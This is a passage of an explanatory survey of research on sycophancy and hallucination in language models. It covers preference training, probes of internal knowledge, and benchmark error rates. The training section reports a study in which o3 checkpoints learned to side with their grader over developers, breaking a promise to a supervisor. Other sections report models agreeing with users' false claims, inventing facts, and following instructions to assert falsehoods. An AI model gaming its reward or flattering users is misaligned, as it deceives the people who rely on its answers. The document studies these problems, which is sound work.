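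Huang and Cai also found that models that give in to pressure at similar average rates do so on different questions, and that post-training largely determines which ones. They tried to predict where the finished Tülu 3 8B would give in, after accounting for questions on which a model changes its verdict without pressure. Using results from Tülu's own DPO checkpoint removed 85% of the remaining prediction error, compared with 19% for results from another model built from the same base. A developer therefore cannot rely on tests of another model built from the same base to find the questions on which a new one will fail.

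The user's wording also affects how often a model agrees. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat, and allowed only "yes" or "no" answers. One version states a preference before the question: "I've settled on Willow. Is it the better choice?" Compared with a neutral question, this version raised agreement in OLMo 3.1 32B by 19 points before DPO and by 42 points after it.

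Recent models from leading companies seem more resistant if the user instead writes "Willow is the better choice, right?" In five of six model families, older releases agreed with this at least as often as with the neutral question, while the newest agreed less often. But plainly stating the preference still raised agreement in 105 of the 106 models, by 24 points on average. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna agreed 28 points less often when the user added "right?" and 48 points more often when the user stated a settled preference.

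None of the four open training pipelines that Parikh tested produced this resistance. Companies may have added a training step that targets leading questions, but it cannot be identified from Parikh's data. The size of the resistance also depends on how the neutral question is worded. Both options in each decision are defensible, so agreeing is not a factual error. The study is most useful as a warning that a model can look resistant under one phrasing and readily agree under another.

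### Training for warmth and for the grader

Developers may want an assistant to sound warm, but training for warmth can make it less accurate. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) estimates the effect with a regression that accounts for model family and question set. Warmth training made wrong answers more likely even on the original questions, with a coefficient of 0.106. The coefficient was 0.220 when the user stated a belief. Agreement with a stated belief therefore cannot explain all of the lost accuracy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a 2026 *Nature* paper by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher as also showing that warmth training can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy.

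Preference training can encourage sycophancy even without human raters. Language models now supply many of the judgements used in this training, as GPT-4o did for OLMo 2. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading instructions for 20 desirable qualities, such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

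They then trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B with a judge that followed these instructions, and other copies with a judge that favoured the opposite quality. After 1,000 steps, models trained for the desirable qualities agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test prompts, compared with 36.9% for models trained for the opposites. The difference was 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps and 1.7 after 500. Supportiveness had the largest effect, at 6 points. The researchers deliberately chose qualities likely to encourage sycophancy. When they tested 20 randomly chosen qualities, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it. The experiment therefore shows that training for a desirable quality can increase sycophancy, but not how often this happens.

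A model can also learn to follow its grader's preferences when they conflict with the developers'. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues studied checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. They trained two copies of each checkpoint, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, while the other set swaps the two preferences.

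Both copies were then given a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. At a late checkpoint, the copy whose documents described a grader that rewards finishing broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the other copy. At an earlier checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%, so the effect of what the model had learned about the grader grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. The tendency to side with the grader also increased on average across 14 coding tests in which the conflict was about style.

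Højmark and colleagues did not test factual questions, so their results are only indirect evidence about fabrication. If the tendency extends to facts, a model might stop inventing details where it predicts a grader will check them but keep inventing them elsewhere. Low error rates on tests that resemble the training questions would then be a poor guide to its behaviour on other questions.

### Resisting pressure without rejecting corrections

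A more truthful judge would remove some sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues instructed a model to be sycophantic, sampled 4,096 answers to each misconception and kept the one that a judge scored highest. For the hardest misconceptions, the chosen answer was sycophantic about 75% of the time when the judge was Claude 2's reward model, but only about 25% of the time with an ideal judge that always prefers the truth. Adding a request for truthful answers to the conversation the reward model scored also helped, but much less than the ideal judge did.

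The user was always wrong in that experiment, so a model that rejected every user's claim would have scored perfectly. In real conversations, users also correct mistakes. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 two-option questions correctly, and users argue for the other option on 10 of its right answers and 20 of its wrong ones. A model that never changes its answers stays at 70 correct, while one that always gives in reaches 80. If users instead object to 30 right answers and 10 wrong ones, always giving in lowers the total to 50. A test that challenges only correct answers would give the model that never changes its answers the higher score in both cases.

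Firmness has the same drawback in practice because, as Yao and colleagues point out, the wider gaps created by post-training make a model harder to correct as well as harder to mislead. A developer who rewards a model for rarely changing its answers may therefore make it overconfident, like the Tülu 3 checkpoints whose confident errors increased.

Language models can score low on sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 released models on 3,298 prompts and found rates of inappropriate agreement from 0.2% to 48%. Every model agreed inappropriately more often when a profile matching the user came just before the question. The increase averaged 7 points and ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21 points for GPT-4o Mini. Every claim in the prompts was false, disputed or impossible to verify, so the test does not show whether the lowest-scoring models would accept a valid correction.

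According to Yao and colleagues, a model that handles disagreement well would keep an answer it is confident in when the user objects without giving a reason, give more weight to a credible source than to a discredited one, and give in less readily the more confident it is. Each behaviour appeared in at least one checkpoint they tested, but no checkpoint showed all three. Qwen 2.5 Instruct came closest on the last. When the user named a different answer, it changed its own on nearly all the questions where it had been least confident, but on only about a quarter of those where it had been most confident.

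This makes it plausible that training could reduce sycophancy without making a model stubborn, but Yao and colleagues could not identify which part of a training recipe produces each behaviour. Qwen 2.5's pattern of giving in less when it is certain helps only to the extent that its confidence is accurate. If a model is certain of a popular myth, the same pattern will make it less likely to accept a correction.

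## Tests of what models know internally

A model that invents a stranger's birthday lacks the date, but it may still have an internal signal that the date is missing. Post-training can teach the model to abstain in response to that signal, but teaching it to abstain is much harder if there is no signal. In other cases, the model stores the right date but fails to produce it. Researchers read the model's internal activity, and sometimes alter it, to tell these cases apart.

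### What a probe can show

As a language model processes text, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from these numbers, such as whether an answer is correct. The usual kind is linear:

P(correct) = σ(w · h + b).

Here h is the list of activations, and σ is the same logistic function that reward models use. Researchers label a set of answers as true or false and adjust w and b until the probe's output matches the labels. The language model does not change. If the probe also works on new questions, the activations contain information related to correctness.

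A probe's success does not show that the model uses the information the probe detects. Researchers chose the probe's weights, and the model's later layers may calculate nothing similar. The probe may also have picked up something that only correlates with truth. For example, models make more mistakes about obscure people, so a probe that detects fame would separate true answers from false ones fairly well. To find out whether a signal affects the answer, researchers have to strengthen or weaken it while the model runs.

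Much of this work builds on *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). The Anthropic team showed models their own answers and asked whether each was true. When the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, gave "true" a probability above 50%, the answer was far more likely to be correct than the model's answers overall.

They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers and used the share of correct ones as the target. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher probability of success to a question it can answer than to one it cannot, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The largest model scored 0.86 on new trivia questions. Without further training, it scored 0.93 on arithmetic, but only 0.69 on writing short programs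 and 0.62 on school mathematics problems.

Kadavath and colleagues trained the whole model to predict whether it would answer correctly, so their result shows that a model can learn to do this. It doesn't show that a model without this training makes such a prediction before answering. Some of the skill may be a general sense of which questions are hard, since two models with different pretraining data each predicted their own success only somewhat better than the other's.

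### The familiar-name circuit

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published by Anthropic researchers in March 2025 (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), describes a mechanism that helps determine whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, answers a question. The researchers trained a second network to approximate the model's calculations using 30 million "features", many of which respond to a recognisable concept. They traced how these features influenced one another on a given prompt, then tested the resulting explanation by altering the features' activity in the original model.

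When a user asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it could find no record of him. When it was given only the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", outside the chat format, it completed the sentence with "pickleball". In a chat, a group of "can't answer" features seems to be active by default, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen it. Michael Jordan's name instead activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model replies "Basketball".

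Most interventions supported this account. When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they weakened those features for Jordan, it sometimes gave hesitant replies such as "Hypothetical". But activating the unfamiliar-name features for Jordan did not make the model refuse, and the interventions had to be far stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes.

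The same circuit can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. It declined when asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the "known answer" features. Suppressing these features strongly enough made the model decline to name a paper by Karpathy, and activating them for Batson made it invent one. This could explain some invented citations, which the statistical argument about facts that appear only once does not explain well.

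Similar signals exist before post-training. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) compared the activations of Google's Gemma 2 base models on known and unknown players, films, cities and songs. A subject counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. One signal responded to unknown subjects of all four types, including altered names such as "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

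The researchers then altered these signals in the chat version of the model and asked it 100 questions about unknown subjects. Strengthening the "unknown" signal made the 2-billion-parameter model refuse almost every time, and removing it from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the "known" signal reduced refusals only slightly. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Since the signals came from the base model, Ferrando and colleagues suggest that post-training linked an existing signal to refusing. If so, a model needs relatively few examples to learn to refuse, which would fit the large effect of a few hundred refusals in Recall Rewrite.

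### Errors about familiar subjects

A signal that detects unfamiliar names can't help when a model confuses two facts about someone famous. The model may say Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two names often appear together. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, separated such errors from guesses about subjects the model barely recognises. For each of 12,293 factual prompts, they blocked information from the subject's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They classed an error as strongly tied to the subject if the change was larger than the average for correct answers.

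| Llama 3 8B | Errors weakly tied to the subject | Errors strongly tied to the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Number of errors | 7,381 | 1,406 |
| Best probe, AUROC | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer, AUROC | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Refusals after training on that kind of error | 82% | 33% |

The probes easily told weakly tied errors from correct answers, but did much worse on strongly tied ones. The probability the model assigned to its answer was useless for detecting strongly tied errors. Refusal training had the same weakness. A model trained to refuse questions that had led to weakly tied errors refused 28% of those that had led to strongly tied errors and 29.5% of those it had previously answered correctly, so it was no better than chance at separating the two.

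Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mostly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, not whether the result is true. Their sorting method favours this conclusion, because it selects strongly tied errors for their resemblance to correct answers. However, these errors also resembled correct answers on measures not used in the sorting. Strongly tied errors are also less common than weakly tied ones, even for well-known subjects. Among the subjects with the most Wikipedia views, they made up 14% of all answers, compared with 34% for weakly tied errors.

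### Facts a model stores but does not produce

Probes can also test whether a model stores a correct answer that it fails to give. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. If the true answer did not appear, they added it. They then measured knowledge of a fact as

K = correctly ranked pairs / all pairs,

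where each pair consists of a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question. Comparing answers to one question means that the subject's fame cannot explain a high score.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, which is a bus, though BMW makes an engine called the B58. Pairing each of two correct answers with each of four incorrect ones gave eight pairs. Ranking the answers by their probability in Gemma 2 9B put the correct answer first in three pairs. Asking the model whether each answer was true did so in five, and a linear probe did so in all eight.

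Across three open models, K was on average 40% higher with the probe than with the best method based on the model's output probabilities. This gap is relative, so a K of 50% would rise to 70%. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma 2 9B. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Under a stricter definition, the figure was 7.2%.

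This knowledge is hard to use. On average, the models' ordinary answers were right 21.2% of the time. Choosing the probe's highest-scoring answer from the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the true answer had always been among the candidates, but only someone who already knows the answer can add it. The probe can recognise some answers that the model almost never generates, so better selection alone cannot recover them.

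*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* used a method that also works on commercial models whose activations outsiders cannot see. It counts a fact as stored if the model can supply it when given the Wikipedia text that precedes it. By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 stored 95% to 98% of 2,150 facts. Without that text, and without written reasoning, the models failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them.

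The stricter standard for recall widens the gap between stored and recalled facts. A fact counted as stored if the model succeeded on either of two tasks, but as recalled only if it answered all four questions correctly. The facts also came from Wikipedia, so the high storage rate does not apply to private people's birthdays. The comparison between obscure and popular facts is more informative. Gemini 3 Pro stored 94.5% of facts from the least-viewed pages and 99.5% from the most-viewed, but it directly recalled only 63% of the stored facts from the least-viewed pages, compared with 85% from the most-viewed. Many errors about obscure subjects may therefore be failures of recall, at least for subjects with a Wikipedia page.

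### False claims learned during training

Reinforcement learning can also add false beliefs. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) describes how this can happen through the reasoning a model writes before its answer. A model might write that Mount Everest is in Arizona, retract this, and still correctly name Everest as the highest mountain. Rewarding the correct answer makes the model more likely to produce the whole text, including the false claim.

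The researchers trained six open models from the Qwen and OLMo families on trivia questions and on questions about a collection of articles and stories. They took false claims from reasoning that had ended in a correct answer, turned each claim into a multiple-choice question, and tested it on the starting model and eight later checkpoints. For each claim h,

m(h) = average recall after the claim was rewarded − recall just before.

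Recall is 1 if the model chooses the false claim and 0 otherwise. Average recall increased by 4.83 percentage points, compared with 0.17 for false claims the models had made on questions outside the training set. The increase was nearly as large for claims the model had retracted. A KL penalty reduced the increase only slightly, from 5.7 to 5.1 points on the questions about articles and stories.

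Harder questions had a larger effect, probably because GRPO, the training algorithm, gives rare successes more weight. Its usual version divides each reward's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation. In a group of eight attempts, a correct attempt gets a weight of about 2.6 if it is the only correct one, but about 0.4 if seven are correct. Training therefore reinforces a false claim much more strongly when it appears in the only correct attempt.

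Models' belief in the false claims grew, but modestly, and the test does not show that they came to prefer these claims to the truth. The options evidently left out the true answer, because "None of the above" counted as correct when the researchers added it. Models chose that option 29.5% of the time before the claim was rewarded and 22.3% afterwards. Atmakuru and Goyal caution that a model that chooses a false claim from a list would not necessarily write it unprompted. However, the claim's probability as a free answer did rise after the update. Over two passes through the training questions, accuracy on new questions improved by about 3 points on trivia and 9 on the articles and stories.

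### Reinforcement learning as improved recall

That gain in accuracy fits other evidence that reinforcement learning helps models find facts they already store. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three models to answer factual questions without written reasoning, rewarding only correct answers. They removed test questions about facts that appeared in the training set, so memorising training answers could not explain the improvement.

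| Accuracy, before → after | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% → 69.9% | 30.2% → 46.4% | 23.5% → 31.4% | 5.4% → 4.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 54.9% → 65.9% | 22.8% → 36.9% | 21.1% → 27.5% | 3.6% → 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.4% → 59.9% | 21.4% → 34.1% | 17.0% → 22.3% | 4.2% → 3.9% |

To see where the gains came from, Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question before training. Among Natural Questions items that a model first answered wrongly, training fixed about 52% of those whose correct answer had appeared 9 to 16 times in the sample, but only 6% to 13% of those whose correct answer had never appeared. Most of the gap between the untrained and trained models disappeared when the untrained models had 256 attempts at each question. Training seems mainly to have made rare correct answers more likely.

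Some of the measured gain may come from the models learning to word answers in a way the judging model recognised. In a check of 200 answers, the judge never accepted one that people rejected, so all the disagreements were correct answers that the judge had rejected. Its agreement with people rose from 89% before training to 95% after.

Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues argue in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) that reinforcement learning teaches models a better way to search the knowledge they store. A reasoning model asked what a medical code means may work from the chapter to the range of codes and then to the code itself. DeepSeek-V3, which normally answers directly, scored 23.7 points below the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on such questions. The gap shrank to 7.5 points when both models were prompted to search step by step.

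Because released models differ in many ways, Zhang and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained Qwen3 8B on questions it could not answer, about facts it had probably never seen, then tested it on common facts that it had failed to recall in three attempts. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the common facts from 0% to 10.1%, while SFT on the same data raised it to 1.0%. The training and test facts involved different relations, so the model must have learned something general about recall. Training on a fixed set of the model's own correct answers raised accuracy to 2.4%, but regenerating those answers throughout training raised it to 9.6%. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gain to training repeatedly on answers from the current version of the model.

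Their evidence from activations is weaker. They compared Qwen2.5 32B with its post-trained versions and found that post-training had changed activations for questions more than those for statements of fact. In the ordinary instruction-tuned version, average similarity to the base model was 0.966 for questions and 0.976 for statements, where 1 means no change in direction. This fits the idea that training changes how a model retrieves facts more than how it stores them, but the difference is small.

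The same kind of training can therefore improve recall and lead models to memorise falsehoods. Yang and colleagues' models wrote no reasoning, so they had no intermediate false claims to memorise. Developers might avoid some of the harm by training recall on answers without reasoning, but they would lose the help that reasoning gives. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models did 6.9% worse on average on recall tasks when the researchers blocked their reasoning.

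### Which errors better recall can fix

Better recall can correct an error when the model stores the fact and sometimes produces it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models stored but could not recall directly, compared with 5% to 20% of those they did not store. Reinforcement learning brought no clear gain on SimpleQA, where the models rarely produced a correct answer that could be rewarded. Llama 3.1 8B improved greatly on Natural Questions but still got more than half of them wrong, and its reward did not favor abstaining over a wrong answer.

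If the model never stored a fact, such as a stranger's birthday, it has to abstain or look the fact up. Abstention is a realistic aim because unfamiliar names produce a distinct internal signal that training can connect to a refusal.

Models have more trouble refusing when they lack a fact about a familiar subject, as with questions about Karpathy's papers. The model recognises the name, so the signal to refuse is weak, and training it to refuse such questions also loses many correct answers. Popular misconceptions probably pose the same problem, since a model may recall a myth much as it recalls a fact. Cheang and colleagues recommend checking these answers against outside sources.

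Supplying a source can also correct a model's estimate of whether it can answer a question. Kadavath and colleagues asked which state's rodeo hall of fame opened in 2013, and their model put its chance of answering correctly at 18%. When they added a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, the estimate rose to 78%. But if an assistant decides when to search, a familiar name may lead it to skip the search, for the same reason that such a name can keep it from refusing to answer.

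## Error rates and incidents in deployed models

Most of the experiments described so far changed one part of a model's training and kept the rest fixed. Companies rarely do this from one commercial model to the next. They change the model's size, pretraining data, reasoning time, access to web search and post-training, often all at once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, describes alignment changes that range from the choice of pretraining data to the grading used in reinforcement learning. Error rates for deployed models therefore show how often users now get false answers, but not how much of any improvement comes from RLHF.

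### Developers' own figures

A system card is a report on a model's training and tests that its developer publishes at release. In the card for GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI compared four models on prompts typical of ChatGPT traffic, with web browsing on. OpenAI used a language model with web access to check the answers for errors. The last column is a rough calculation from the other figures.

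| ChatGPT prompts, browsing on | Claims that were wrong | Answers with a major false claim | Correct claims per answer | False claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 0.3 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 1.0 |

Of the two reasoning models, gpt-5-thinking made about 70% fewer false claims per answer than its predecessor, o3, and only 6% fewer correct ones, so making fewer claims explains little of its improvement. The comparison between gpt-5-main and GPT-4o, which answer without long reasoning, is less favourable. The newer gpt-5-main made about 0.4 fewer false claims per answer but also 0.9 fewer correct ones, a loss of more than two correct claims for each false one avoided. Some users may still prefer its shorter answers.

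These rates apply to ordinary conversations in which the model can search. Many questions in those conversations are easy, and the model can answer others from the first page it finds. When Kalai and colleagues gave GPT-5 the short, difficult questions of SimpleQA, it got 44% wrong. The low rate for ChatGPT traffic is the better guide to everyday use, but the SimpleQA rate better shows what happens when a model lacks a fact.

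Later cards do not continue the same series. According to Aigazine, a news site, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 gives these rates for three successive reasoning models:

| Figures in the GPT-5.2 card | Claims that were wrong | Answers with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The rate of major errors rose with GPT-5.1, then fell with GPT-5.2. Aigazine describes the improvement as 30% to 40%, which fits the 34% drop from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, but the drop from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 is only 21%.

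The first row's results for GPT-5 Thinking also differ greatly from those in the model's own card. The share of answers with a major error is 7.3% instead of 4.8%, while the share of wrong claims is about a quarter of the earlier figure. The prompts, the grader or the way of splitting answers into claims must have changed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) warns that safety benchmark scores from different cards are generally not comparable, because graders and datasets change. The same evidently applies to factual errors, so only models within one table can be compared.

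OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3 reports more errors from the newer model than from its predecessor o1. On PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures, o3 answered 59% correctly and 33% wrongly, while o1 answered 47% correctly and 16% wrongly. Among the questions each model failed to answer correctly, o3 gave a false answer to about 80% and o1 to about 30%, which means o3 was much less likely to decline to answer when it lacked the fact. Both are reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning, so neither reasoning nor more training of this kind reliably makes a model decline in such cases.

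In its cards, Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is markedly less prone to hallucination and sycophancy than Sonnet 4.6, but it has a reservation about "wet blanket" responses. The reservation suggests that a developer can overshoot when training a model not to flatter.

*Honesty & Hallucinations* summarizes the card for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model from April 2026. On factual questions in several languages, the model was wrong on 12.1% and replied "Unsure" to 55.2%. If the remaining third were correct, it gave a false answer to 18% of the questions it did not answer correctly. On a separate set of questions with false premises, it rejected the premise in 80.0% of cases, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

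After an earlier decline, the tendency to guess rose in Mythos 5.1, a model in Anthropic's most capable line. According to Anthropic, it abstains less often than Mythos 5 when answering from memory, so it gives more correct answers and more wrong ones, with a slightly lower net score. It is also more likely to follow a developer's instruction to assert something it knows to be false, if it judges the harm to be low.

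OpenAI's newest flagship, GPT-6.2, may be another example. A Chinese review, 极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), reports that the model did well on official benchmarks but that developers found it unstable and more prone to hallucination. Early users' complaints are weak evidence of an error rate, because people post about failures more than about correct answers.

### What models do when they lack a fact

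Artificial Analysis, an independent model-testing company, publishes *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark that tests whether models guess. It began with 6,000 questions in six broad fields, including law, health and software engineering. A language-model agent wrote the questions from academic and industry sources, and the models being tested answer from memory.

The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. A separate net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer.

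In April 2026 Artificial Analysis listed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model, with 57% of questions correct. Its reported hallucination rate was 86%, which is the share of the other 43% that it answered wrongly. GPT-5.5 was therefore wrong on about 37% of all questions (0.86 × 43%) and declined or partly answered about 6%. News reports often mistake the hallucination rate for a share of all answers.

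Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy. By December the leading model was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, with 79% of questions correct and a net score of 67. The difference means about 12% of its answers were wrong. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, and Gemini 4 Argon was also at 4%. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that Carbon's rate was the lowest among models with at least 45% of questions correct. Google had not released Carbon at that time.

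Carbon's accuracy must be below about 66%, because a higher figure would have put it among the top three net scores, all of which belong to versions of Fable 5.2. This gives a range for its other results:

| Model | Correct | Wrong, among all questions | Wrong, among questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (original test) | 57% | 37% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (v1.1) | 79% | 12% | about 57% |
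| Gemini 4 Carbon (v1.1) | 45–66% | 1.4–2.3% | 4.2% |

Fable 5.2's total of wrong answers is low mostly because it answers many questions correctly. When it doesn't answer a question correctly, it gives a wrong answer more than half the time rather than leaving it unanswered. Carbon answers fewer questions correctly but gives a wrong answer to only about one in 24 of the rest. Users who can check answers might prefer Fable 5.2, while those who have to act on them unchecked might prefer Carbon.

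Carbon's result shows that a model with wide knowledge does not have to guess whenever it lacks a fact, at least on short questions. This rules out the strongest version of the claim that fabrication persists. The result is unlikely to come from memorised questions, since 86 models scored almost the same on the published questions as on questions kept private, with a correlation of 0.991 and an average difference of 0.2 points.

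A low hallucination rate means much less if the model knows very little. In June 2026 the lowest rate on the original test was 1%, which Artificial Analysis recorded for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. A model that small can reach 1% only by declining to answer most questions. In December another very small model, LFM3-1.7B, had the third-lowest rate, at 8%. Carbon is more impressive because it has a low rate and also answers at least 45% of the questions correctly.

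The 4% rate is also a sharp drop for Google, whose earlier Gemini 3 Flash had a hallucination rate of 91%, according to TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart*. The two figures come from different versions of the test, and Gemini 3 Flash is a faster, cheaper kind of model, but these differences seem too small to explain the drop. Greater knowledge does not explain it well either, since the measure leaves out every question a model answers correctly. Something must have changed in how the model responds when it is unsure. The change most likely came from post-training, given how strongly rewards for abstention affected smaller models in controlled experiments. But longer reasoning could also help a model detect its own uncertainty, and the benchmark results do not separate the two effects.

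The remaining 4% does not show whether the tendency is gone. A model can abstain from a short question with a single reply, but in a biography it has to identify each doubtful date as it writes. The benchmark also counts partly correct answers in the denominator but not as hallucinations, so an answer that mixes a right detail with a wrong one can lower the rate. A single instruction that favours guessing might also make the model answer when it would otherwise abstain, as happened with GPT-5 mini.

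Overall scores on the benchmark have risen quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched it in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above zero, so they gave about as many wrong answers as correct ones. According to the same article, Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus led because it guessed less, while models from OpenAI and xAI did well because they could answer more questions correctly. Thirteen months later the leading score was 67, on a version of the test that gives most models lower scores than the original.

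### Longer conversations and searching

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests models in conditions closer to professional work. It starts conversations from 950 questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, then asks follow-up questions. The model must cite a source for its factual claims. A second model searches the web, opens the cited documents, including PDF files, and checks whether they support what the first model wrote.

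With web search, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had the lowest error rate of the configurations tested, but about 30% of its checked claims still failed. Without search, about 60% failed.

Search therefore halved the errors without any change to the model's training. It mostly reduces citations of papers that do not exist, because the model can copy real titles from the search results. The model may still credit a real paper with a finding it does not contain. These errors remained common in the benchmark, and they are harder for readers to catch because a quick check shows that the paper exists.

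Errors can also accumulate over the conversations. Once a model has invented a case or a guideline, the invention becomes part of the text it reads before its next reply, and later answers can build on it. A test made up of single questions cannot detect this. The HalluHard rates are not comparable with those of AA-Omniscience, because HalluHard counts claims in long answers with required citations and AA-Omniscience counts short answers. The HalluHard rates also come from older models than Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, so the current rates may be lower.

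Models still make errors when they are given the text in advance. Voss reports that in July 2026, hallucination rates on the company Vectara's leaderboard for simple summarising were 7% for GPT-5.4 and 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and less capable model. The document contained everything the model needed, so greater knowledge was of little help.

Language models can also affirm a false statement when a user keeps repeating it. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*, describes a study that tested seven models this way, using false statements such as that a square has five sides. Depending on the model, between 0.08% and 12.3% of the replies affirmed the false statement. Some models switched unpredictably between accepting and rejecting the same statement.

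Small rates per reply can add up over a conversation. If each reply had an independent 12.3% chance of affirming the statement, a ten-reply conversation would contain at least one affirmation 73% of the time. At 0.08%, the figure would be under 1%. Real replies are not independent, so these figures only illustrate how widely current models differ on the same test.

### Older findings retested on newer models

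Many of the best-known studies of hallucination and sycophancy tested models that few people still use. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated 50 widely cited findings on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend over the models' release dates and estimated how much of the original effect remained by the end of September 2026. They counted a finding as "expired" if a fifth or less of the effect remained.

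| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | inventing citations; abandoning correct answers when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 | hallucinations in specialised fields; invented names of software packages |
| Persists | 8 | mostly preferences and judgement |
| Strengthened | 3 | praise that follows a user's preference |

One outdated finding comes from a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder, who asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, for short literature reviews and found that 55% of its citations were fake. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that they rarely invented citations, although some still did. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, summarises their case study as showing that the best current models have a fabrication rate at or near zero.

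A finding can count as "expired" before the effect reaches zero. If the effect is the share of fake citations, it only has to fall from the original 55% to a fifth of that, or 11%, which means about one citation in nine could still be fake. A finding can also count as expired based on the overall trend while the effect stays strong in particular models. The case study is better evidence here because it is based on the citations themselves.

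The improvement fits the statistical argument that invented citations are avoidable. A larger model can store more titles, a model with search can look them up, and a model trained to abstain can leave them out. Queen and Zou compared finished models that differ in all of these respects, so their comparison cannot separate the effects of size, search and training. Hallucinations in specialised fields have lessened but not disappeared, which also fits the argument, because facts in those fields are more likely to appear only once in the training text.

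The results for sycophancy are mixed. Newer models are more likely to praise something after the user has said they like it, but less likely to drop a correct answer when the user objects. Six of the eleven findings about sycophancy and deception expired, and only one of the three strengthened findings concerns flattery. On sycophancy, the headline of Губайловский's Russian report on the study, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* ("AI models no longer invent references but flatter more and more"), mentions only the increase in flattery.

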